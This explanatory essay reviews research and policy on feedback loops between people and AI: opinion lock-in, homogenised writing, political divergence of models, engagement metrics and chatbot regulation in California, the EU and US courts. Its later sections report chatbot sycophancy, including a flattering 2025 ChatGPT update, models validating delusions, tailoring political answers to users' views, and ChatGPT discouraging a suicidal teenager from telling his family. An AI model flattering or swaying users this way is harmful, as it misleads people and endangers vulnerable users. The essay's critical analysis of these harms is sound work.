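In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues attribute convergence to people counting the same evidence twice. Suppose 100 people and one AI system are estimating the same unknown number. Each person makes noisy measurements and tells the AI their current belief. The AI combines these beliefs and reports the result to everyone. People treat the report as independent evidence, although it is partly based on their own earlier beliefs. This makes them more confident, which in turn makes the AI's next report more confident.

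Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means as much as their own. With n people, the gain over one trip round the loop is

n × λ₁ × λ₂

If the gain is 1 or less, everyone's estimate eventually reaches the true value. If it is above 1, the loop multiplies the earliest measurements faster than new ones arrive, and the group becomes ever more certain of a wrong value. In the researchers' simulations, estimates approached the truth when the gain was 0.9 and missed it in every run when the gain was 1.1.

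The theorem doesn't establish how wrong the group will be. If 100 people make independent errors, the errors largely cancel out even in their first measurements, so the group may lock in to a value close to the truth. A misconception that everyone shared at the start would be more dangerous, but the model doesn't include one.

The researchers then replaced the numbers with opinions. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small language model, played 100 people with views on topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline would benefit future generations. In each round, the same model played an expert who summarised all 100 statements, and the simulated people updated their views. On all four topics, opinions bunched near one end of the scale. This is weak evidence about real people, because the researchers told the simulated ones how much to trust the expert and gave them no new facts.

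### ChatGPT conversations before and after updates

Qiu and colleagues looked for lock-in among real users by analysing WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a website over about a year. They used a language model to extract the concepts in each conversation, then arranged the concepts in a tree from general to specific. Their main measure of diversity is 1 if the concepts in people's messages are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. They mostly applied it to concepts about morality, politics or religion.

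If the loop narrows people's thinking, diversity should decline over time. It fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. The decline should also speed up when the model is updated to a version trained on more recent human data. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three updates in the data. The researchers then followed heavy users individually and found that updates had a negative effect on all six versions of the measure. Only two of these effects were statistically significant, and the one on the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

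Even a clear drop would not establish its cause. A new version may differ from the old one in its abilities, tone and refusals, any of which could change what people ask about, whether or not the model had learned from users. Other events around the same time could also affect the trend. And people can write about fewer political topics without changing their political opinions. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. They suggest that AI companies are well placed to find out, because they can run randomised experiments and follow users for longer.

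### Whether AI help makes writing and ideas more alike

Experiments on writing provide stronger evidence of convergence, though they test only AI's effect on people, not people's effect on AI. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked native and non-native English speakers to write metaphors. Some worked alone, some received metaphors from an AI, and some thought of their own metaphors and used AI only to help explain them. The table shows how similar each metaphor was, on average, to the rest of its group's metaphors on the same topic.

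| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrote alone | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggested metaphors | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI helped explain their own metaphors | 0.426 | 0.409 |

AI suggestions made the metaphors more alike and left no detectable difference in variety between native and non-native speakers. AI help with explanations had no significant effect on the metaphors. But when the researchers compared metaphors and explanations together, the texts in both AI groups were more alike than those of people who wrote alone, so AI made people's wording more uniform even when the ideas were their own.

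Independent raters judged the metaphors written with AI ideas more creative. Each writer therefore has a reason to accept the suggestions, even though the group ends up with less variety.

Other research also suggests a loss of variety. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, estimated that AI help reduces the diversity of ideas by 0.86 standard deviations (95% interval 0.40 to 1.33), but it used only six results from 1,017 participants. According to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), Sourati and colleagues analyzed 880,000 texts from outside the laboratory and found that style became more uniform while the core content stayed the same.

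AI may also lead people to argue less firmly. Abdulhai and colleagues had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave a random 55 of them an AI assistant. Neutral essays were nearly 70% more common among those who had the assistant write much of the text. The assistant may not have caused this difference, because only about half of the 55 chose to use it that heavily, and people without a firm opinion may have been more likely to do so.

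Switching to another company's model may not restore variety. Abdulhai and colleagues had models from three companies revise 86 student essays from 2021, and the models all changed the essays in a similar direction. The students' own revisions were smaller and more varied.

Researchers disagree about how similar different models' answers are in general. In 2025, Liwei Jiang and colleagues described an "Artificial Hivemind" in which models from different companies converge on the same few ideas. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute the evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They found that 20–32% of pairs of answers with different ideas counted as convergent by the original standard, partly because any two answers to the same question have something in common. The original pairs met that standard two to three times as often, so some excess similarity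 remains. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 models and found that 80.5% involved a river, though time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

Neither team asked people the same questions, and people might also compare time to a river. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) does compare AI's product ideas with people's. Ideas from GPT-3 or GPT-4 were less varied in all five of its datasets, but the size of the difference ranged from small to very large, and both models are now old.

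### Convergence without retraining

People can become more alike even if the model never learns from them. In a mathematical model by Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, each writer settles on a mixture of their preferred style and the AI's:

final style = (1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × AI's style

If everyone gives the AI a weight of λ = 0.5, the differences between writers are half as large as they would otherwise be. Retraining the shared AI on everyone's writing changes the style writers move towards, but not how close together they end up.

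Personalisation does change that. Suppose each writer has their own version of the AI, which takes a share ρ of its new training data from that writer and the rest from everyone. The fraction of the original differences that remains is

(1 − λ) / (1 − ρλ)

| Weight on the AI's style (λ) | No personalisation (ρ = 0) | Half (ρ = 0.5) | Full (ρ = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 50% | 67% | 100% |
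| 0.8 | 20% | 33% | 100% |

With full personalisation, each AI ends up imitating its user, and people keep all their differences. The fraction of their differences that people keep can't exceed 100%, so nothing in this model pushes them further apart than they would have been without AI. Thejaswi and colleagues chose the model's settings for illustration and did not estimate them from real writers.

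### How political groups could end up with different models

Törnberg and colleagues call the process that could drive groups apart the "centrifugal alignment spiral". It happens only if people with different politics choose different models, feedback from those audiences pushes the models apart, and the new differences make people sort themselves further.

The evidence that people sort themselves comes from the experiment with 1,884 Americans and four AI systems. The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' choices was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 points in a later task that paid for accurate answers. Participants also returned 71% of the time to a model they had previously preferred.

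*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) reports stronger sorting between two fact-checking bots, one designed to lean left and the other right. About 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning bot and 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. But 75% of moderates also chose the left-leaning bot, so people probably weren't choosing on political fit alone.

To test whether feedback pushes models apart, Törnberg and colleagues trained pairs of identical open models on 500 survey questions. For each question, the model wrote eight answers, and 50 simulated users compared them. A simulated Democrat always preferred the answer most popular among Democrats to the least popular one, and a simulated Republican did the same for Republicans. In each pair, one copy got 90% of its feedback from Democrats and the other got 90% from Republicans. The researchers then asked both copies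 160 new questions on which the parties disagree strongly.

| Model | Questions on which the two copies gave different answers |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 40.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 20.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 12.1% |

These are averages over five runs. In every run, the copies differed on average in the expected political direction. The effect sometimes spread to subjects that the training had left out. When the researchers removed a whole policy area from Qwen's training, its two copies still disagreed on about 40% of the questions in that area. In the other two models, the spread was weaker or less consistent.

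The experiment was a stress test, so these percentages don't estimate what happens in real products. All the feedback was synthetic, the 90/10 split was deliberately extreme, and real Democrats and Republicans often disagree with their own party. With gentler training, the copies of Qwen and Mistral differed on only 3–4% of questions. The researchers also didn't train two copies on the same mix of feedback, so some of the disagreement may be random.

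They then tried pooling, which means training both copies partly on feedback from the whole population. This experiment used a smaller version of Qwen, with one run per setting.

| Share of feedback from the whole population | Questions with different answers |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

With full pooling, both copies learned from the same population, so the remaining 3.8% is probably chance.

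### Whether the spiral would grow

Törnberg and colleagues combined choice and training in a simulation with 5,000 users and four models. In the main version, small initial differences between the models grew, and the models generally kept their initial left-to-right order. When the researchers shuffled the feedback so that no model learned from its own audience, this divergence largely disappeared.

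Growth depends on α, which measures how strongly political fit affects users' choices. While the models still differ only slightly, the simulation's equations imply a loop gain per round of about

1 + 0.05 × (0.41α − 1) − 0.01

Here 0.05 is a model's pull towards its audience, 0.01 is its pull back towards neutral, and 0.41 is users' average distance from the political centre. The choice experiment doesn't determine α, because the same gap could come from a strong response to small perceived differences or a weak response to larger ones.

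| Gap between the parties' choices | Perceived difference between models | α | Loop gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10.3 points | Larger | 1.0 | 0.96 |
| 10.3 points | Smaller | 2.1 | 0.98 |
| 19.9 points | Larger | 2.0 | 0.98 |
| 19.9 points | Smaller | 4.0 | 1.02 |

The differences grow only in the last case, which is the setting of the main simulation. Raising the pull towards neutral from 0.01 to 0.05 would lower the gain in that case to 0.98. But the formula leaves out users' habit of returning to the same model, which could make the differences grow in a borderline case.

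Nobody has measured the last link, whether people would sort themselves further in response to differences that feedback has created. Existing products differ politically. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that when asked to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races in the 2026 US midterms, Grok picked the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT picked the Democrat in 97%. OpenAI objected that the test used a developer interface and didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The gap isn't evidence of a spiral, because a developer's own instructions can produce such differences, as they did in Grok's explanations of posts about abortion.

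### The same division inside one model

A single model can also serve both sides by answering them differently. Törnberg and colleagues tested this by training models on balanced feedback that identified each user's party. Mistral then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to 19–24% of questions, while Qwen did so for 3–4%. Mistral had shown the smallest differences between separately trained copies and Qwen the largest, so personalisation might partly replace division between models. The evidence for this is weak because each model was run only once.

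Some deployed assistants already adapt to users' politics. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems. The simulated users revealed randomly assigned political views and then asked a direct question, such as whether abortion should be legal. On a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), GPT's answers averaged 8.4 for strongly liberal users and 4.8 for strongly conservative ones. Gemma, a Google model, never took a position. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users but in only 3% of its answers to everyone else.

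All six systems adapted to the user's opinion of pineapple on pizza. Timoneda concludes that their restraint on political questions reflects developers' policies, since the systems can tailor their answers.

The effect was much smaller in an audit of 160 real ChatGPT users just before the midterms. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), participants asked their own accounts the same questions with memory on and off. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. The answers differed mostly in emphasis, and only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright. These results are preliminary. The scripted users had stated their views just before asking, whereas memory may hold only scattered hints about a person's politics,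 which could explain the smaller effect.

A model may influence opinions most when it both knows about the user and is inclined to agree with them. In the simulated group discussions in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), giving a model a profile of the user had no meaningful effect on opinions unless the model was also instructed to agree or disagree. With those instructions, a model that had the profile influenced opinions much more than one that didn't. A model with neutral instructions made opinions more moderate, especially in groups of like-minded people.

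### What favours each outcome

The outcome depends on how many different models people use, whose feedback each model learns from, and how much it adapts to each user. The table is based largely on the simulations and mathematical models above.

| Models | Feedback | Personalisation | Likelier result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One, or several similar ones | Pooled from all users | Weak | People become more alike |
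| Several, chosen partly for their politics | Separate for each audience | Weak | Groups may move apart |
| One | Pooled, but linked to each user's views | Strong | Individual differences survive, and political division may appear inside the model |

Groups can move apart while people become more alike overall. Suppose two equally large groups have average opinions of 40 and 60 on a 100-point scale, with a standard deviation of 20 within each. The standard deviation across everyone is √(20² + 10²), or about 22. If the averages move to 35 and 65 while the standard deviation within each group falls to 10, the overall standard deviation drops to √(10² + 15²), or about 18. Researchers who measured only the overall spread would find convergence, although the gap between the groups had grown by half. To detect both changes, they would have to measure the spread within groups and the gap between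 them separately.

Pooling feedback keeps models from drifting apart, but it can also strengthen the loop behind lock-in. Suppose people and AI systems give each other a weight of 0.12 in Qiu and colleagues' formula. If two models each learn from a separate group of 50 users, each loop has a gain of 50 × 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.72, so neither group locks in. If both models learn from all 100 users, the gain rises to 1.44, which is enough for lock-in. This assumes that each person's influence stays the same as the group grows, which Qiu and colleagues doubt.

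Pooling also requires deciding whose preferences count. If one party's supporters give more feedback, a simple pool favours them. Weighting the parties equally would correct that but could still leave smaller groups with little influence. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for training on individual preferences instead, but acknowledges that this could trap people in filter bubbles.

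A developer might avoid part of this trade-off by personalising style while pooling feedback on political and factual questions. That would preserve variety in writing, where the evidence of convergence is strongest, without giving each party's supporters their own answers. But the developer would have to check that the model wasn't inferring users' politics from the way they write.

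## What companies and lawmakers have changed

How developers respond to these loops depends partly on how their companies measure success. In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm, which it later bought, to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who later headed ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial because colleagues had until then cared mainly about whether their demonstrations impressed people. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

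### What a return visit shows

OpenAI defends this measure by saying that people return because ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Kleinberg and colleagues' model of moreish content gives this argument some support. In the model, people overstay on impulse but decide beforehand whether a visit is worth making, so a return is better evidence of what they want than a long session. Someone who comes back the next day has also had time to find out whether yesterday's advice worked.

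People may never find out that a chatbot is flattering them. Users who tried the flattering April 2025 update came back more often, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments said they were more likely to return to a chatbot that took their side.

A count of daily users can also rise for several reasons. Suppose 400 of a product's 1,000 users open it on an average day. The count rises by 5%, to 420, if 50 people with the same habits join, or if the existing users open the product on 42% of days instead of 40%. They might open it more often because it has become more useful or because they find it harder to leave alone.

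### The complaints about GPT-5

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in place of GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe GPT-5 as less validating and more likely to push back against delusional thinking. Some users complained that it was colder and felt they had lost a friend. By mid-October, Sam Altman had written that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company let customers choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as candid, quirky or friendly.

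That month Turley also declared a "Code Orange". He told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

People grew attached to a warm model, objected when OpenAI replaced it with a cooler one, and got some of the warmth back. This looks like a feedback loop that runs through managers' decisions instead of training data. The order of events fits that explanation, but the reporting doesn't show whether complaints or competition mattered more to OpenAI's decision. The people most affected may have been a small minority. In a sample of conversations OpenAI analysed after the release, 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is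 about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

Selectable personalities give users some control over how a chatbot behaves. People who dislike flattery can avoid it, but those most drawn to a friendly chatbot can choose more flattery. Users may also choose based on a first impression, which Kirk and colleagues' month-long experiment suggests is a poor guide.

OpenAI had seen users become emotionally dependent on chatbots before ChatGPT existed. In 2020, the companion app Replika was using OpenAI's language model, and many users fell in love with their chatbots. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and anxiety. The two companies stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, said that some of the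 harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In late 2025, OpenAI planned to lift the ban and allow adults to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT.

### Tests that can stop a launch

After the April 2025 update, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its prerelease checks. It also planned an early trial for users who want to give feedback, and said its release notes would explain known limitations.

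The Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the update, but the safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users.

A blocking test interrupts the loop when the company chooses a version to release, because users' approval is no longer enough to get a model released. How well this works depends on what the company compares the new version with. If the test allows each version to endorse false beliefs up to 1 percentage point more often than its predecessor, ten releases could add 10 points without any of them failing. A fixed limit would stop this drift. The April rollback shows that the predecessor can be a poor baseline, since OpenAI went back to a version that Altman considered too sycophantic. OpenAI's promise doesn't specify either kind of limit, and the company judges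 its own compliance.

Outside tests suggest that GPT-5 behaved better than GPT-4o. In October 2025, Common Sense Media, a children's online safety non-profit, and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared the two models. They found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and giving advice suited to the condition, but missed harmful patterns over a longer conversation. The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI on its study of emotional use also found a significant improvement in simulated crises, though GPT-5 still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. Jain and colleagues' finding that a memory profile of the user did not significantly increase GPT 5.1's sycophancy also suggests improvement.

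The remaining weaknesses matter for feedback loops because delusions and dependence develop over many exchanges. OpenAI says it has since made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations. The outside comparisons cover whole models, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from launch tests. They are also more than a year old, and companies update these products often.

ChatGPT now encourages people to take breaks during long sessions, but experience with similar tools on social media is discouraging. The European Commission, the EU's executive, preliminarily found that TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss to help people control their use (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It reached the same preliminary conclusion about the tools on Instagram and Facebook, including those that are on by default for teenagers (*Commission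 preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026).

### Which part of the loop the law reaches

Lawmakers, regulators and courts have acted on different parts of these loops, and many of their measures are not yet final or in force.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it targets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Disclosure that the chatbot is AI, and responses to suicidal users |
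| California's SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Signed, with most duties starting in July 2027 | Users' ages, and the design of chatbots for children |
| EU cases under the Digital Services Act | Preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta | Design, and the signals used for ranking |
| EU KIDS Act | Proposal | Users' ages, ranking signals, and chatbot features that foster dependence |
| Meta's settlement with American states | Agreed in August 2026 | Teenagers' ages, time on the apps, and some design features |
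| Los Angeles verdict against Meta and Google | Both companies appealed in July 2026 | The cost of harming users |

### Companion chatbots in California

SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbots are AI and to have protocols for suicide and self-harm. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must take extra steps, including reminding the user every three hours to take a break. Disclosure can correct a user's mistaken belief that the chatbot is a person, but it doesn't change the replies or the data that shape later ones. It may also do little to reduce the effect of flattery. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, agreeable replies swayed people's judgement about equally whether the researchers said they came from a human or an AI.

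Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, replaces the rules for minors with much stricter ones. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. For chatbots in apps, the phone's operating system will mostly provide the age. On the web, the state's draft regulations would accept facial age estimation or identity documents, but not a user's own statement. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the package of bills signed that day also limits chatbot sessions.

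From July 2027, operators that allow child users must switch off persistent memory and push notifications by default. Both features affect feedback loops, because notifications bring people back and memory carries the effects of one conversation into the next. Jain and colleagues' results on memory profiles suggest that having memory off by default could reduce flattery of children, but it won't prevent flattery from building up within one long conversation.

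The law covers any chatbot that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations, which probably includes some general assistants. But an operator that identifies and excludes minors avoids nearly all the new duties. Adults gain protection only if the operator chooses to treat all users as minors.

Operators must also assess risks to children, including severe psychological harm, before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot. They must submit to independent audits as well. A test before release can catch a chatbot that endorses a delusion, but it can't show whether children who use the chatbot see less of their friends six months later.

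### Europe's challenge to engagement ranking

Since 2024, the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, has required services open to minors to protect minors' privacy, safety and security. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that services adapt their recommender systems for this purpose, according to *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026).

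In 2026, the European Commission challenged how the largest platforms are designed, for adults as well as children. In preliminary findings against TikTok in February and Meta in July, it criticised infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented".

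According to the February finding, TikTok also disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as minors' use at night and how often people open the app. OpenAI treats a measure similar to the second of these as a sign of usefulness. People may open an app often because it is useful or because they use it compulsively, so a company needs other evidence to tell which. It could, for example, ask its most frequent users whether they would like to use the product less.

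The finding of 6 November concerns a feedback loop. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more someone interacts with a kind of content, the more of it TikTok recommends, which can be harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Investigators chose to examine videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, and found that the repetition was harmful. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials called it the first enforcement action of its kind that they knew of anywhere.

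The Commission also judged TikTok's ways of breaking the loop ineffective, because refreshing the feed helped only briefly and tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. It wants TikTok to base recommendations on what people say they want instead of on signals such as viewing time.

Officials drew on internal documents, about 20,000 videos and advice from psychologists and psychiatrists. They keep their testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which also prevents outside researchers from checking the results. Some independent evidence supports the first half of the loop, in which the recommender responds to what a user watches. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (Dittmer, 2026) cites Amnesty International research in which a child's account went from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones in less than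 an hour. That research doesn't measure how the videos affect a viewer's mood, or whether a worse mood leads to more such viewing.

TikTok calls the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and says it gives people direct control over what they see. None of the three findings is final. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine each company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the Meta finding contestable. Dittmer supports the TikTok case but thinks the law works too slowly, because it relies on platforms' own risk reports and leaves regulators to prove a breach without clear standards. She proposes binding standards that companies would have to prove they meet.

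The KIDS Act, which the European Commission proposed in September, would set some standards for children. *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law* (Smalley, 2026) reports that it would set a minimum age of 15 for opening a social media account. From age 13, children could use a restricted account through a parent's account for at most an hour a day. The European Parliament and member states still have to agree to the act.

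The proposal would also forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. The effect depends on how much weight the other signals get. In the invented example of two posts, the insult scored 1.15 on engagement and the bus timetable 0.34. Suppose the platform adds 0.1 points for a post the user has asked for and subtracts 0.1 for one they have asked not to see. It would no longer rely solely on engagement, but the insult would still rank higher, with 1.05 points to the timetable's 0.44. The timetable would rank higher only if each adjustment exceeded about 0.4 points.

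The proposal would bar chatbot features that simulate relationships with minors in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, asks where engagement ends and dependency begins, and how a provider could test for harm that may emerge only over time. Kirk and colleagues' method of tracking liking and sadness over four weeks partly answers the second question, but their participants were adults, and repeating such a study with children would raise ethical problems.

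### Verdicts and settlements in the United States

American courts have mostly dealt with social media. In Los Angeles, a jury held Meta and Google liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who says she got hooked on their platforms as a child. A judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Both companies have appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The jury decided who was responsible for one person's harm and did not estimate how the platforms affect people on average.

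Much more money is at stake in the settlement that Meta reached with state attorneys general on 26 August 2026, during a separate trial. Meta admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to pay at least $12 billion. Shahid (2026), in *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired*, lists the main changes for users under 18:

- a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can change
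- no access between midnight and 6 a.m.
- no push notifications during school hours
- the option of a feed without personalisation

These terms mainly limit exposure. During the permitted hours, Meta can still rank the default feed for engagement, and the settlement doesn't address infinite scroll. Teenagers who switch to the other feed may still see posts from accounts that ranking led them to follow, as Gauthier and colleagues' study of X suggests.

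Within a year, Meta must also be able to tell children, teenagers and adults apart to a set standard of accuracy. Meetali Jain of the advocacy group Tech Justice Law objected that the settlement relies too much on parental controls and leaves in place algorithms designed to keep children on the platforms. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes both her and supporters who welcomed the option to turn algorithmic feeds off.

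Meta will pay about $5 billion more, extend the night-time block and tighten the daily limit if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept equivalent obligations. This condition addresses a real problem, since a company that restricts use on its own may lose users to rivals that don't. OpenAI's Code Orange shows how strongly such competition can affect a product. But Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, found no precedent for a company paying state officials to impose rules on its competitors. She warns that such private deals can achieve what the US Constitution would not let states require by law, and that users have little chance to challenge them.

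TikTok then settled with Alabama for $116.2 million, plus another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general follow. Keller considers TikTok's product commitments weak compared with Meta's, and EU officials said the deal addressed the recommender in less depth than their own case.

Litigation over chatbots is at an early stage. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, including one from the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who took his own life after months of conversations with ChatGPT. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis hotline but also discouraged him from telling his family. After his parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized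 and three died. Such cases justify precautions, but they don't show how often the chatbot caused the crisis.

### Outcomes that nobody has to track

None of these measures appears to require a company to follow the same users for a year and publish what happened to their loneliness, beliefs or skills. The Meta settlement comes closest to opening the necessary records. An independent auditor will have access to raw data and internal documents, and Meta must correct any material weakness the auditor finds. However, the auditor's job is to check whether Meta carries out the agreed changes. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, also expects that the states will have to keep the reports confidential.

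Keeping a random group of users on an older version is the best way to measure a loop's long-run effect, but it can be dangerous when the newer version adds a safety feature and the users don't know they lack it. Martin describes an internal TikTok review, reported by Bloomberg, which revealed that the company had kept about 10% of its users from receiving changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. One of those users was a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. The review doesn't show that the changes would have saved him.

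A company could give all users a new safeguard in random order over several weeks, so that nobody goes without it for long. This would reveal quick effects, such as a change in night-time use, but not effects that take a year to develop. To study those, researchers could recruit consenting adults, compare versions that the company has no reason to think differ in safety, and stop the trial if one group starts to do worse.
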